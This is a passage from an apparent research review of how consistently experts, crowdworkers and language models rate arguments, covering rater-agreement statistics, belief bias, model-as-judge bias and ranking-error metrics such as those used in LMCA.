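A yes-or-no question exaggerates small differences. If two raters both find a counterexample borderline, one may accept it and the other reject it, which counts as complete disagreement. Two LMCA raters' scores would correlate at roughly 0.72. If raters with that correlation each accepted the best 32% of the items and rejected the rest, their kappa would be about 0.5 (assuming their underlying judgements follow a bell curve). So the change of question and statistic could explain about half the gap between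 0.72 and 0.27. Researchers with access to LMCA could check this by converting its scores to yes or no at a fixed cutoff and calculating kappa.

It can't explain the whole gap, because the importance scores were graded and their correlations were also low, ranging from 0.23 to 0.52 with an average of 0.42. "Importance" may be a vaguer criterion than strength, which LMCA's rubric defines at length.

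Raters may also agree more after practicing together. LMCA's main raters had discussed many of their disagreements, so they had a shared idea of what each score meant. Drucker and Mahowald don't report any discussion among their raters. They could ask the raters to discuss half of the counterexamples, then see whether they agreed more when rating new ones that nobody had discussed.

The counterexamples may also have been too similar in quality to produce a high correlation or kappa, since all 60 came from one model in the first few rounds. LMCA's critiques are more varied. Adding some obviously good and bad counterexamples would probably raise agreement even if the raters' judgment didn't improve.

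The hardest explanation to test is that counterexamples rely on intuition. The human raters often explained themselves with remarks like "classic!" and "seems totally fine", whereas Opus nearly always quoted the definition and suggested a change. Nobody can look up whether make-believe is a game, for example. But raters can disagree about whether a case falls under the concept or about whether the definition covers it, and a researcher could separate these disagreements by asking the two questions in turn.

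A case about accusing shows why this would help. The definition involved saying that someone did something wrong, and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought the mother was accusing the child and that the definition already covered this. The fifth couldn't tell whether the definition required the act to be wrong or only required the speaker to say it was. A clearer definition could settle the fifth rater's question, which is about how to read the definition, the kind of problem that also caused the most trouble in LMCA. It wouldn't help with the make-believe case, though, if people use the word "game" differently.

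### Moral reasoning without a moral answer key

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral reasoning of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts on moral cases, and 52 (75%) compared the verdicts with a reference answer, which might come from crowdworkers or experts. Only 27 (39%) assessed the quality of the reasoning.

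Snoswell and colleagues think the reference answers are a mistake. They argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and that combining their judgements into one answer key can make the key inconsistent, as List and Pettit showed. They would rather test whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable. This allows more than one acceptable verdict, but someone still has to decide which verdicts are unacceptable, and people will disagree about that too.

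One alternative is to ask people which of two responses reasons better. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, had 590 members of the public compare pairs of responses to moral dilemmas, written by language models or by other members of the public. For each pair, the raters said which response was better at each of five tasks:

- identifying the morally relevant features of the case
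- weighing the features
- giving reasons why they matter
- combining the reasons into a conclusion
- noticing what further information would help

On average, 72% of raters chose the more popular response. About 12 people judged each comparison, and if they had chosen at random, the average majority would have been 61%. Kilov and colleagues confirmed that the agreement was better than chance, but it was not much better.

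### Scoring against a list of considerations

Another approach is to have experts list what a good answer should contain. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy to write such lists for 1,000 dilemmas. Some dilemmas are everyday ones, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. Others concern an AI system acting on its own, such as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

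The lists contain 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma. Most describe something a response should do, such as identify a stakeholder or explain how two considerations bear on each other, and fewer than a tenth describe something it should avoid. Experts weighted each criterion from 1 to 3 for importance, with a minus sign for faults. A response that meets all the positive criteria and commits none of the faults scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0. A second expert reviewed each list and could change it.

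Two experts who checked the same responses agreed closely on whether each criterion was met (kappa 0.75). This is much higher than the agreement on counterexamples, but the question is easier, because a rater can see that a response mentions the patient's family without having a view on whether it should. The second expert edited an existing list of criteria, so nobody knows how similar two independently written lists would be.

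Chiu and colleagues also checked whether the lists favour particular conclusions. For each of 30 dilemmas, an expert from one group wrote a good analysis supporting a randomly chosen option, and an expert from another group wrote one supporting the other option. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, with no significant difference, which Chiu and colleagues take as evidence that the lists are neutral. But this comparison could miss a strong bias. Even if every list heavily favoured one option, the two averages would still be similar, because random assignment would have each group arguing for the favoured option about half the time. A better test would check whether the gap between the two analyses of each dilemma was larger than differences in the writers' skill could explain.

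Chiu and colleagues scored the reasoning that 14 language models produced before answering. The models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. Their scores barely correlated with their results on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, possibly because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so mentioned more of the listed points. On a second version of the score, which penalises length, the largest model came first in four of the five families compared, which suggests that the first ranking partly reflected how much the models wrote.

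### When the list is disputed

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores reflect the lists more than the models. Lazar also co-wrote the review that criticised moral answer keys. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write a list of criteria for each dilemma, as the experts had done, instead of discussing it. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models included 84% to 89% of the points on the human lists, whereas the same models' ordinary responses had scored 68 to 72.

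This result is less impressive because a much weaker model did nearly as well. The list by Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, covered 81% of the human points. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of the relevant considerations. Alternatively, many of the criteria may be things anyone would list for almost any dilemma, or the model doing the matching may have accepted loose matches.

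The models' lists also contained points that the experts had left out. Across 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only on a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only on the human one, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. The kinds of points matter more than the total:

| Kind of point | Only on the human list | Only on a model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
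| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |
| Uncertainty and limits of one's perspective | 285 | 829 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |

Most of the models' advantage comes from the last row, which includes advice such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way and suggesting practical steps. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these points may not be moral considerations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also helped decide which points were unique, and its own lists had the largest advantage, 4.4 to 1.

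They also complain that the human criteria are too specific. MoReBench instructed its experts to include only what most good responses would contain, but some criteria combine several demands or require a point to be made in a particular way. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this instruction and proposed rewrites, which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. Together they changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

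This shows that the wording has a large effect on scores, but not that the new wording is better, because less demanding criteria are always easier to meet. If a criterion requires a response to explain how a consideration affects the decision, and the rewrite requires only a mention of it, the rewrite has removed the part that tests reasoning. The rewritten criteria also separate the models less: the models' scores span 7.6 points instead of 11.7.

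A list of good considerations can itself become a disputed answer key. A utilitarian and a Kantian could agree not to grade a response's verdict, but disagree about whether it should lose marks for ignoring a promise that no longer benefits anyone. Even if they agreed that the promise belongs on the list, they could disagree about its weight. A response also gets no credit for a good point that nobody had listed, which is a serious flaw on questions where people hope to find new arguments. An LMCA rater reads each critique afresh and can reward an unexpected point, but the score then depends more on that rater's judgement.

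A list also can't easily measure how coherent an argument is. Zhu and Lazar say that this kind of scoring can't test for fallacies or for coherence between the reasoning and the recommendation. A response could mention every consideration on the list and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

### Grading intelligence reports

People who graded intelligence reports ran into the same difficulty. After failures of analysis before the 9/11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, the US government adopted standards for the reasoning in its intelligence reports, with a detailed marking scheme. Among other things, the standards require analysts to explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and argue clearly. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different people would apply the scheme in the same way. After two hours of training and practice, fifteen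 arts and humanities graduates with experience of marking essays graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems.

The raters complained of "box-ticking", because the scheme gave marks for including something even when it was done badly. One said it rewarded "just putting headings and separating information". Another noticed that a report could score very well without answering the question.

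Individual graders were not reliable. Marcoci and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls if one rater is consistently stricter than another. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which they class as poor. Averaging several raters' scores helped a great deal, because one person's random errors partly cancel another's. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, predicts the improvement. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

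R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The predictions are close to what the study found:

| Raters averaged | Measured reliability | Predicted from one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters per report. Improving the marking scheme can increase reliability as much as adding raters. When they dropped the criterion on charts and other visual material, which raters applied very inconsistently, the reliability of three raters rose to 0.76, almost what six raters achieved with the full scheme.

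Most LMCA critiques have a single rating. The formula suggests that averaging three people's scores would raise reliability from about 0.72 to 0.89, though the gain would be smaller if the raters tended to make the same mistakes. Marcoci and colleagues also warn that even consistent grades may not measure good reasoning. Their results may not carry over to real intelligence work. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, notes that the official procedure also uses three raters, though in a somewhat different way, and that outsiders don't know how reliable it is in practice.

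### Short arguments on public issues

Computer scientists have collected far more ratings than philosophers have, mainly to build software that can find or improve arguments. Their raters usually judge a few sentences on a topic such as banning plastic water bottles.

In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (2017), Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues had three experts score 320 texts from debate websites on 15 aspects of quality. They measured the experts' agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. For the two experts who agreed most on each aspect, alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality.

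In an earlier trial with 20 texts, agreement among seven raters was at most 0.22. They then discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines. Much of the apparent doubling in agreement after the discussion could come from selecting the raters who agreed, because the later figures are for the best pair and the 0.22 is for all seven raters. The three raters who agreed most in the trial had already reached between 0.23 and 0.60, depending on the aspect.

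These experts also agreed slightly more about overall quality than about any of its parts. This counts somewhat against the idea that people agree more easily when they score separate dimensions, though the differences were small. The experts may not have judged the parts separately, because their scores for an argument's logical soundness, persuasiveness and contribution to the debate each correlated with overall quality at more than 0.8.

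Crowdworkers agreed much less in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019), which collected 30,497 short arguments on 71 controversial topics and asked ten people about each one. The raters said whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument unchanged in a speech, whatever their own opinion. Their average kappa was 0.12, even though they came from a group that had been relatively consistent in earlier tasks. When the same people said which side each argument was on, their kappa was 0.83, so carelessness doesn't explain the low agreement.

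Pooling made these ratings somewhat more reliable. Gretz and colleagues split the ten raters of each argument into two groups of five, and the groups' scores correlated at 0.42. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.41 if we treat the kappa of 0.12 as the reliability of one rater. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.9 would require about 66 raters per argument. Even then, the scores wouldn't measure quite what LMCA's do, since people may refuse to recommend an argument because of its grammar.

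Large differences in the pooled scores predicted other raters' preferences much better than small ones did. When these raters compared two arguments directly, they preferred the higher-scoring one 66% of the time if the scores were within 0.25 of each other, and 90% of the time if they differed by 0.5 to 0.75. These figures exclude pairs on which these raters were divided.

Asking raters to compare two arguments directly avoids differences in how they use a rating scale, but each pair still needs more than one rater. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on 13,952 human comparisons of arguments. The best model agreed with the human choices at a kappa of 0.49. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with those choices more or less than the model did.

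In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets of argument ratings and found that agreement between raters was generally moderate. They argue that several different ratings of the same argument can be valid, so researchers should publish each person's ratings and not only the average. Only 24 of the datasets include individual ratings. For three datasets, researchers had removed raters who disagreed with the others, which raises agreement whether or not the remaining raters were right. Only five datasets record where the raters stood on the issue, so for most of them nobody can check whether people gave higher ratings to arguments for their own side.

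## Whether opinions about the conclusion distort ratings of the argument

Psychologists regularly find that people give higher ratings to arguments for their own side. If this belief bias is strong enough, a rater's score for an argument about utilitarianism mostly reflects whether the rater is a utilitarian, and scoring arguments instead of verdicts achieves very little.

### Valid arguments for conclusions nobody believes

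Logic puzzles make a clean test because whether a conclusion follows has a right answer. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave British students short passages and asked whether a conclusion followed if everything in the passage was true. In one example, the premises were that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes aren't addictive, which is hard to believe. Everyone knows that some addictive things aren't cigarettes, but this doesn't follow from the premises, because expensive cigarettes could be the only addictive things.

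The table shows how often students said that a conclusion followed:

| | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The students accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones overall, so logic did influence them. But when logic and belief conflicted, they gave the right answer only 27% of the time in the first experiment, 48% in the second and 43% in the third. The instructions for the third experiment stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage, but the bias remained.

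### Worse reasoning or a lower bar

In the first experiment, when students believed the conclusion, they accepted 92% of the valid arguments and 92% of the invalid ones, so they seemed unable to tell them apart. When they didn't believe it, their acceptance rate was 38 percentage points higher for valid arguments than for invalid ones. For decades, most psychologists took this pattern to mean that belief changes how well people reason.

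*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes the challenge that Dube, Rotello and Heit made to this view in 2010. Suppose readers call an argument valid when their impression of its validity is strong enough. Believing the conclusion might then only mean that a weaker impression is enough, so people accept more arguments, both valid and invalid. If the impressions follow a bell curve, the same difference between two arguments can produce acceptance rates of 50% and 69%, or of 90% and 96%. A smaller gap near the top of the scale therefore doesn't prove that people are reasoning less well.

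Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that belief in the conclusion didn't generally affect people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, favour the explanation that people set a lower bar for calling an argument valid when they believe its conclusion. Trippas and colleagues are more cautious about that interpretation, because believable arguments might seem more valid to people, which would produce the same data without any change in the bar.

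If belief raises the ratings of all arguments for a conclusion by the same amount, a rater can still put those arguments in the right order, and the scores go wrong only when someone compares arguments for different conclusions. If belief makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad, the order is unreliable too. The reassuring result has exceptions. *The neural correlates of belief bias* cites a 2013 study which found that belief also affected accuracy among people with higher cognitive ability, on complex syllogisms and when there was no time limit. These conditions seem similar to those of expert rating.

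### Arguments about politics

Most arguments that people want scored aren't syllogisms, and raters have to judge the premises as well as the logic. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, showed 48 undergraduates two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that supported their view more convincing and criticised the other. Lord and colleagues also reported that the two sides disagreed more after reading both studies.

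Later researchers have confirmed the biased ratings more consistently than the polarization. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* concludes that real polarization after mixed evidence happens, but not often. Some people who seem to become more extreme have only moved from no opinion to a moderate one. The biased ratings are the bigger problem for argument scoring because they distort scores even if nobody changes their mind.

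*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people judged arguments that conflicted with their beliefs to be weaker, partly because they spent longer on them and tried harder to refute them. Some of the faults they found may have been real, so a rater's low score for an unwelcome argument could be more accurate than the same rater's high score for a welcome one, which the rater checked less.

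The best recent evidence comes from Deans-Browne and Singmann, in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*. They asked Americans how far they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then asked them to rate the quality of one argument about each. The good arguments used evidence from a non-partisan debate website, and the bad ones relied on fallacies such as circular reasoning (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*). People preferred the good arguments, but their belief in the claim affected their ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did (Hedrih, 2025, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*).

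That ratio depends on the materials, since quality would have mattered more if the bad arguments had been worse. The raters were also untrained members of the public. Stronger evidence comes from the self-contradictory arguments that Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote for both sides of each topic. The two versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics.

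In the version with good and bad arguments, Deans-Browne and colleagues found no evidence that belief affected how well people told the two apart, as we would expect if belief adds or subtracts a fairly constant amount from an argument's rating. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found the same preference for one's own side among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

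### Whether expertise protects philosophers

Philosophers have much more practice than the public at assessing arguments for views they reject, but there isn't much evidence that this keeps their opinions from distorting their assessments. In a study published in 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people similar moral cases in different orders. They found that the order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some of them may have chosen principles to fit the answers they had just given.

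Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up in 2015 using trolley cases and a choice between medical programmes described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues were no less affected by order and wording. Making participants wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce these effects either.

These experiments tested verdicts on cases, not ratings of arguments, and the 2020 PhilPapers survey found no clear order effect for most of the question pairs it tested. But many arguments in ethics use a verdict on a case as a premise. If the order of the cases changes how wrong it seems to push a man in front of a trolley, it presumably also changes how strong an objection based on that verdict seems.

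Philosophers' ratings of arguments are harder to interpret. Theist philosophers rate arguments for God's existence more highly than atheist philosophers do, but some may have become theists because they found those arguments good. A better experiment would ask philosophers to rate equally good arguments for views they accept and views they reject, on topics where they hadn't read the literature.

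Knowledge might make the bias worse by giving people more material for attacking arguments they dislike. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge asked people to read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants argued against the ones they disliked and accepted the rest uncritically, and politically sophisticated participants were among those whose attitudes polarized most. However, LMCA raters with opposite views about one critique's conclusion agreed on the critique's strength, though only after discussing it.

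### When doubting the argument is reasonable

A rater who distrusts an argument because of its conclusion isn't necessarily biased. If a valid argument has a very improbable conclusion, at least one of its premises is probably false, which is why Moore could reject the sceptic's conclusion and infer that a premise was false. The same reasoning applies to evidence.

Suppose a study of the death penalty is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one 50% of the time. Erin is 90% confident that the death penalty deters murder. If the study reports that it does, she should conclude that the study is 62% likely to be sound. If it reports the opposite, she should conclude that it is only 26% likely to be sound. For Farid, who is 90% confident that there is no deterrent effect, these figures should be reversed. So the students in the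 1979 experiment could have rated the two studies differently without being irrational.

But like Carla and Dev with the objection to utilitarianism, Erin and Farid should still agree about how much the result should change their odds. A study like this reports deterrence 70% of the time if the death penalty deters murder and 30% of the time if it doesn't. A report of deterrence should therefore multiply their odds that it deters by 7/3, and a report of no deterrence should divide them by 7/3, so one study of each kind should leave them where they started. Their priors affect how likely they think the study is to be sound, but not how much weight its result has. If a rater gives an argument a low score just because its conclusion is improbable, the prior counts twice, once in the score and again when someone uses the score to revise an opinion.

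*A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) argues that even polarization is consistent with unbiased evaluation of evidence. This requires something the example leaves out, such as background knowledge that leads people to interpret the same result differently.

The Bayesian defence doesn't work for the logic puzzles, because students had to treat the premises as true, and an argument's validity doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is believable. The defence also does little to explain the self-contradictory political arguments, because both versions had essentially the same premises.

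### Language models as judges

Language models are easier to test than people, because a researcher can show the same model thousands of matched arguments. Gubelmann and Karray (2025), in *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements*, tested 16 configurations of models on simple arguments about politicians. In one argument, the premise is that every Republican politician is superior to every Democratic one, and the conclusion is that a Republican politician is superior to a Democratic one. Swapping the parties reverses the political message but does not change the logic. Replacing "superior" with "taller" in the premise makes the argument obviously invalid.

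In English, the models' mistakes favoured the Democrats on balance, with an average net bias between 3% and 6% depending on how many worked examples the models saw first. Gubelmann and Karray found no clear bias in a German version about Swiss parties, and OpenAI's GPT-4o showed hardly any in English. An irrelevant sentence about the sun rising every day affected the models' judgements more than politics did. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and many were poor at the task whatever the topic.

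In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that stay neutral when answering a contested question also stay neutral when judging arguments about it. They tested five models on divisive questions, including moral dilemmas and political controversies. On the controversial questions, the share of neutral responses was 46 to 68 percentage points lower when a model scored each side's arguments separately than when it answered the question. When it compared the two arguments directly, the share was 79 to 96 points lower.

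This result may be less alarming than it looks, because Radharapu and colleagues counted a judge as neutral only if it declared a tie or gave both arguments the same score. A judge can prefer an argument without agreeing with its conclusion if it is the better of the two. A fairer test would hold the quality of the arguments constant.

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, came closer to doing this with 15 models. They asked the models to rate the persuasiveness of one-sentence claims that gave no evidence. One model gave 1 out of 7 to the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 and 6 to the claim that it cannot. People gave both a 1. A judge could reasonably call a claim persuasive because everyone already accepts it, so part of the gap may come from how models interpret "persuasive". But some models also gave very different scores to well-written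 essays with the same structure and opposite conclusions. For essays on harmful claims, the difference was 3.4 points for one of Google's Gemma models and 0.24 for one of Meta's Llama models.

Zahraei and colleagues also created a belief in a model and measured how its ratings changed, which is difficult to do with people. They trained the model on 1,002 documents praising Soriel Anvik, an invented person. Its score for the bare claim that Anvik is smart rose from 1 to 6, and its score for one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These examples are extreme, and the average changes were between about 1 and 1.7 points. But the results show that the belief caused the change in the ratings, since there are no facts about Anvik that the ratings could have reflected.

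### What might reduce the bias

Scoring separate dimensions might reduce this bias, because a rater's opinion of a position has less bearing on centrality than on strength. The third syllogism experiment showed that telling raters to ignore their opinions isn't enough. Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that told models to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement, and none removed the bias on harmful or false claims. In 88% of the failures they analysed, the model's output stated that the claim had no evidence but still gave it a high score. A separate score for evidence might have recorded that lack of evidence, even if the overall score stayed biased.

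Averaging scores from raters with opposed views can also reduce bias. If a utilitarian scores an objection to utilitarianism 0.2 too low and a critic scores it 0.2 too high, their average is right. The gap between their scores also roughly measures how much their views affect their ratings. The average is reliable only if the two biases are about equally large and the panel includes every relevant view.

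*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three model judges chosen from the left, right and centre of the models tested. The judges agreed closely about the political leaning of responses, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. However, they gave a response written to be balanced an average score of 15.5, with little variation, on a scale where positive numbers meant left-leaning. If that response was balanced, the judges shared an error that averaging their scores couldn't remove.

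*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) explains why panels of model judges often disappoint. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors cuts the accuracy of their majority vote from 78% to 71% by the paper's formula, which is hardly better than one judge. Finding judges that make different mistakes helps more than adding judges with the same training.

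Having people compare two arguments can keep them from accepting weaker arguments for conclusions they like. In the first two experiments of *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), people saw two syllogisms together, chose the valid one, and showed no evidence of belief bias. A general readiness to say "valid" doesn't help anyone choose between two arguments. But the models that Radharapu and colleagues tested were least neutral when they compared arguments for opposite sides. It may be safer to compare two arguments for the same conclusion, since the rater's opinion of it should affect both.

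Matched arguments for opposite conclusions are still useful for detecting bias, as long as they are equally good. Even the choice of writer can make them unequal. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models were more persuasive when defending positions they already favoured, although their arguments against those positions got higher quality ratings in direct comparisons. Swapping the parties in an otherwise identical argument avoids this problem, but few philosophical arguments can be reversed this way.

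Blinding works best for information that raters don't need. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, 2026) found that showing a model judge an earlier score pulled its own rating toward that score. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could check that a database transfer had worked still marked it as a failure after a false warning attributed to an expert. It is therefore worth hiding other people's scores and opinions until a rater has finished. Hiding which side an argument favours may matter less in some settings. When *Poli-Bias* (2026) removed country names from responses about international conflicts, its model judges' scores barely changed.

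The conclusion of a philosophical argument is much harder to hide. A rater could check the logic with letters in place of the disputed terms, but no one can judge whether "all A are B" is plausible, so someone would still have to judge the premises in their original wording. Another rater could do that without seeing the conclusion, though anyone who knew the subject would often guess it.

Researchers can ask raters for their opinions about the conclusion and check whether these predict their ratings of the argument. Deans-Browne and Singmann worried that stating an opinion first might make people rely on it more, so in one experiment they had half the participants rate the arguments first. The order made no apparent difference to the ratings.

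## Language models tested and trained on argument ratings

Researchers can test how well a language model judges arguments by having it rate the critiques in LMCA and comparing its scores with the experts'. The result depends on how they compare the scores, because a model can be good at telling which of two critiques is better and still score both far too high.

### Checking whether the order is right

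The LMCA paper uses two measures. One is the custom weighted loss, which combines the differences between two raters' scores. The other is the weighted pairwise ranking error, which depends only on whether the model puts critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert. Cooper and colleagues calculate it from the overall scores, taking each pair of critiques in turn:

- If the model ranks the two critiques in the same order as the expert, the error is 0.
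- If it ranks them the other way round, the error is the difference between the expert's two scores.
- If it gives both the same score, the error is half that difference.

They average these errors over all the pairs for a position, then average the results over all positions.

Suppose an expert and a model rate three critiques of one position:

| Critique | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
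| B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The model correctly puts A and B above C, but wrongly puts B above A. The expert's scores for A and B are 0.5 apart, so the error is:

(0.5 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.17

The model did better than guessing on these three pairs, although its error is no better than the 0.173 that random ratings get on LMCA. The error depends partly on how far apart the expert's scores are. The scores in these pairs are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 apart, and guessing would get each pair wrong half the time, for an average error of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 6, or 0.27. Guessing gives a lower error on LMCA because the scores for critiques of the same position tend to be closer together, about 0.35 apart on average. Two models' errors are therefore comparable only if the models rated the same critiques.

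The weighting makes trivial mistakes count for little. If the expert rated two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that reverses them has an error of only 0.02 on that pair, and the expert might have reversed them too on another day. Without the weights, the measure would essentially be Kendall's rank correlation, a standard way to compare two rankings, and reversing these two critiques would count as much as preferring a worthless critique to an excellent one.

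Squared error, the average of the squared differences between the two sets of scores, is more familiar but can be badly misleading here. Suppose another model gives A, B and C scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The order is exactly right but the scores are much too high, so the squared error is 0.25. A model that gives every argument 0.5 regardless of its content has a squared error of only 0.11. Ranking error reflects how well the two models judge arguments much better, since it is 0 for the first and 0.27 for the second.

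Squared error also rewards hedging. Cooper and colleagues imagine that every expert rating is 0 or 1 and that a model picks the right one 80% of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, its squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error falls to 0.16, although the model is no better at telling good critiques from bad. On the real dataset, a model can also lower its error by expecting the average critique to score around 0.3 rather than 0.6, which isn't the skill the test is meant to measure.

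The custom weighted loss has a milder version of the same problem. In the 2025 tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a ranking error of 0.118, clearly better than the 0.152 of OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the custom loss (0.375 against 0.312), presumably because its scores were further from the experts' scale. Gemini would be the better choice for picking the best of several critiques, but ranking critiques well isn't enough to judge whether a single new one deserves a 0.9.

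A drawback of the ranking error is that it ignores positions with only one critique. The 2025 results came from 856 pairs across 255 positions, few of which had a good mix of strong and weak critiques. Cooper and colleagues say they aren't sure which measure is best.

### How models did in 2025

The table shows the ranking errors of some well-known models in the 2025 paper, measured against Emery Cooper's ratings. The margins of error are about 0.02.

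| Model | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

A model that put every pair in the wrong order would have an error of about 0.35, twice the error of random ratings. GPT-5's error was 23% of 0.35, which means it got about 23% of the pairs wrong if we weight each pair by the gap between Cooper's scores. The weakest models tested did no better than random ratings.

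The models' ranking broadly matched their general ability, and newer and larger models usually did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. Cooper and colleagues had considered two reasons why more capable models might not do better. Developers train chatbots to please their users, which could make them too ready to accept a bad argument, and safety training could make them reluctant to question widely held ideas.

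Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it. It reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and left it unchanged in one. The changes were mostly small compared with the margins of error. The error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 but rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt told every model to think step by step, so the models without extended reasoning probably wrote out some reasoning too. Cooper and colleagues still believe that longer reasoning can help. Their best guess is that companies train it mainly on mathematics and coding, where they can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments.

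They also found that these models often rated a critique wrongly after very little reasoning. Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia's first premise was typical. Showing a model some examples with their ratings made it reason more thoroughly, which prevented some mistakes.

On the 52 critiques that at least four people rated, the experts' first ratings had ranking errors between 0.007 and 0.024 against the average of everyone's final ratings. GPT-5's error was 0.068. This suggests that the experts ranked the critiques much more accurately, but the margin of error on GPT-5's figure was 0.07, and the final average included the experts' own ratings.

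### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA and two other tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. On each part, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible score.

| Part | Weight | What it measures | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Agreement with expert ratings of critiques | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Logical consistency of beliefs and preferences | 100 |
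| DTBench | 20% | Right answers to questions about decision theory | About 100 |

Noise in LMCA's human ratings limits the highest achievable score on the whole index to about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

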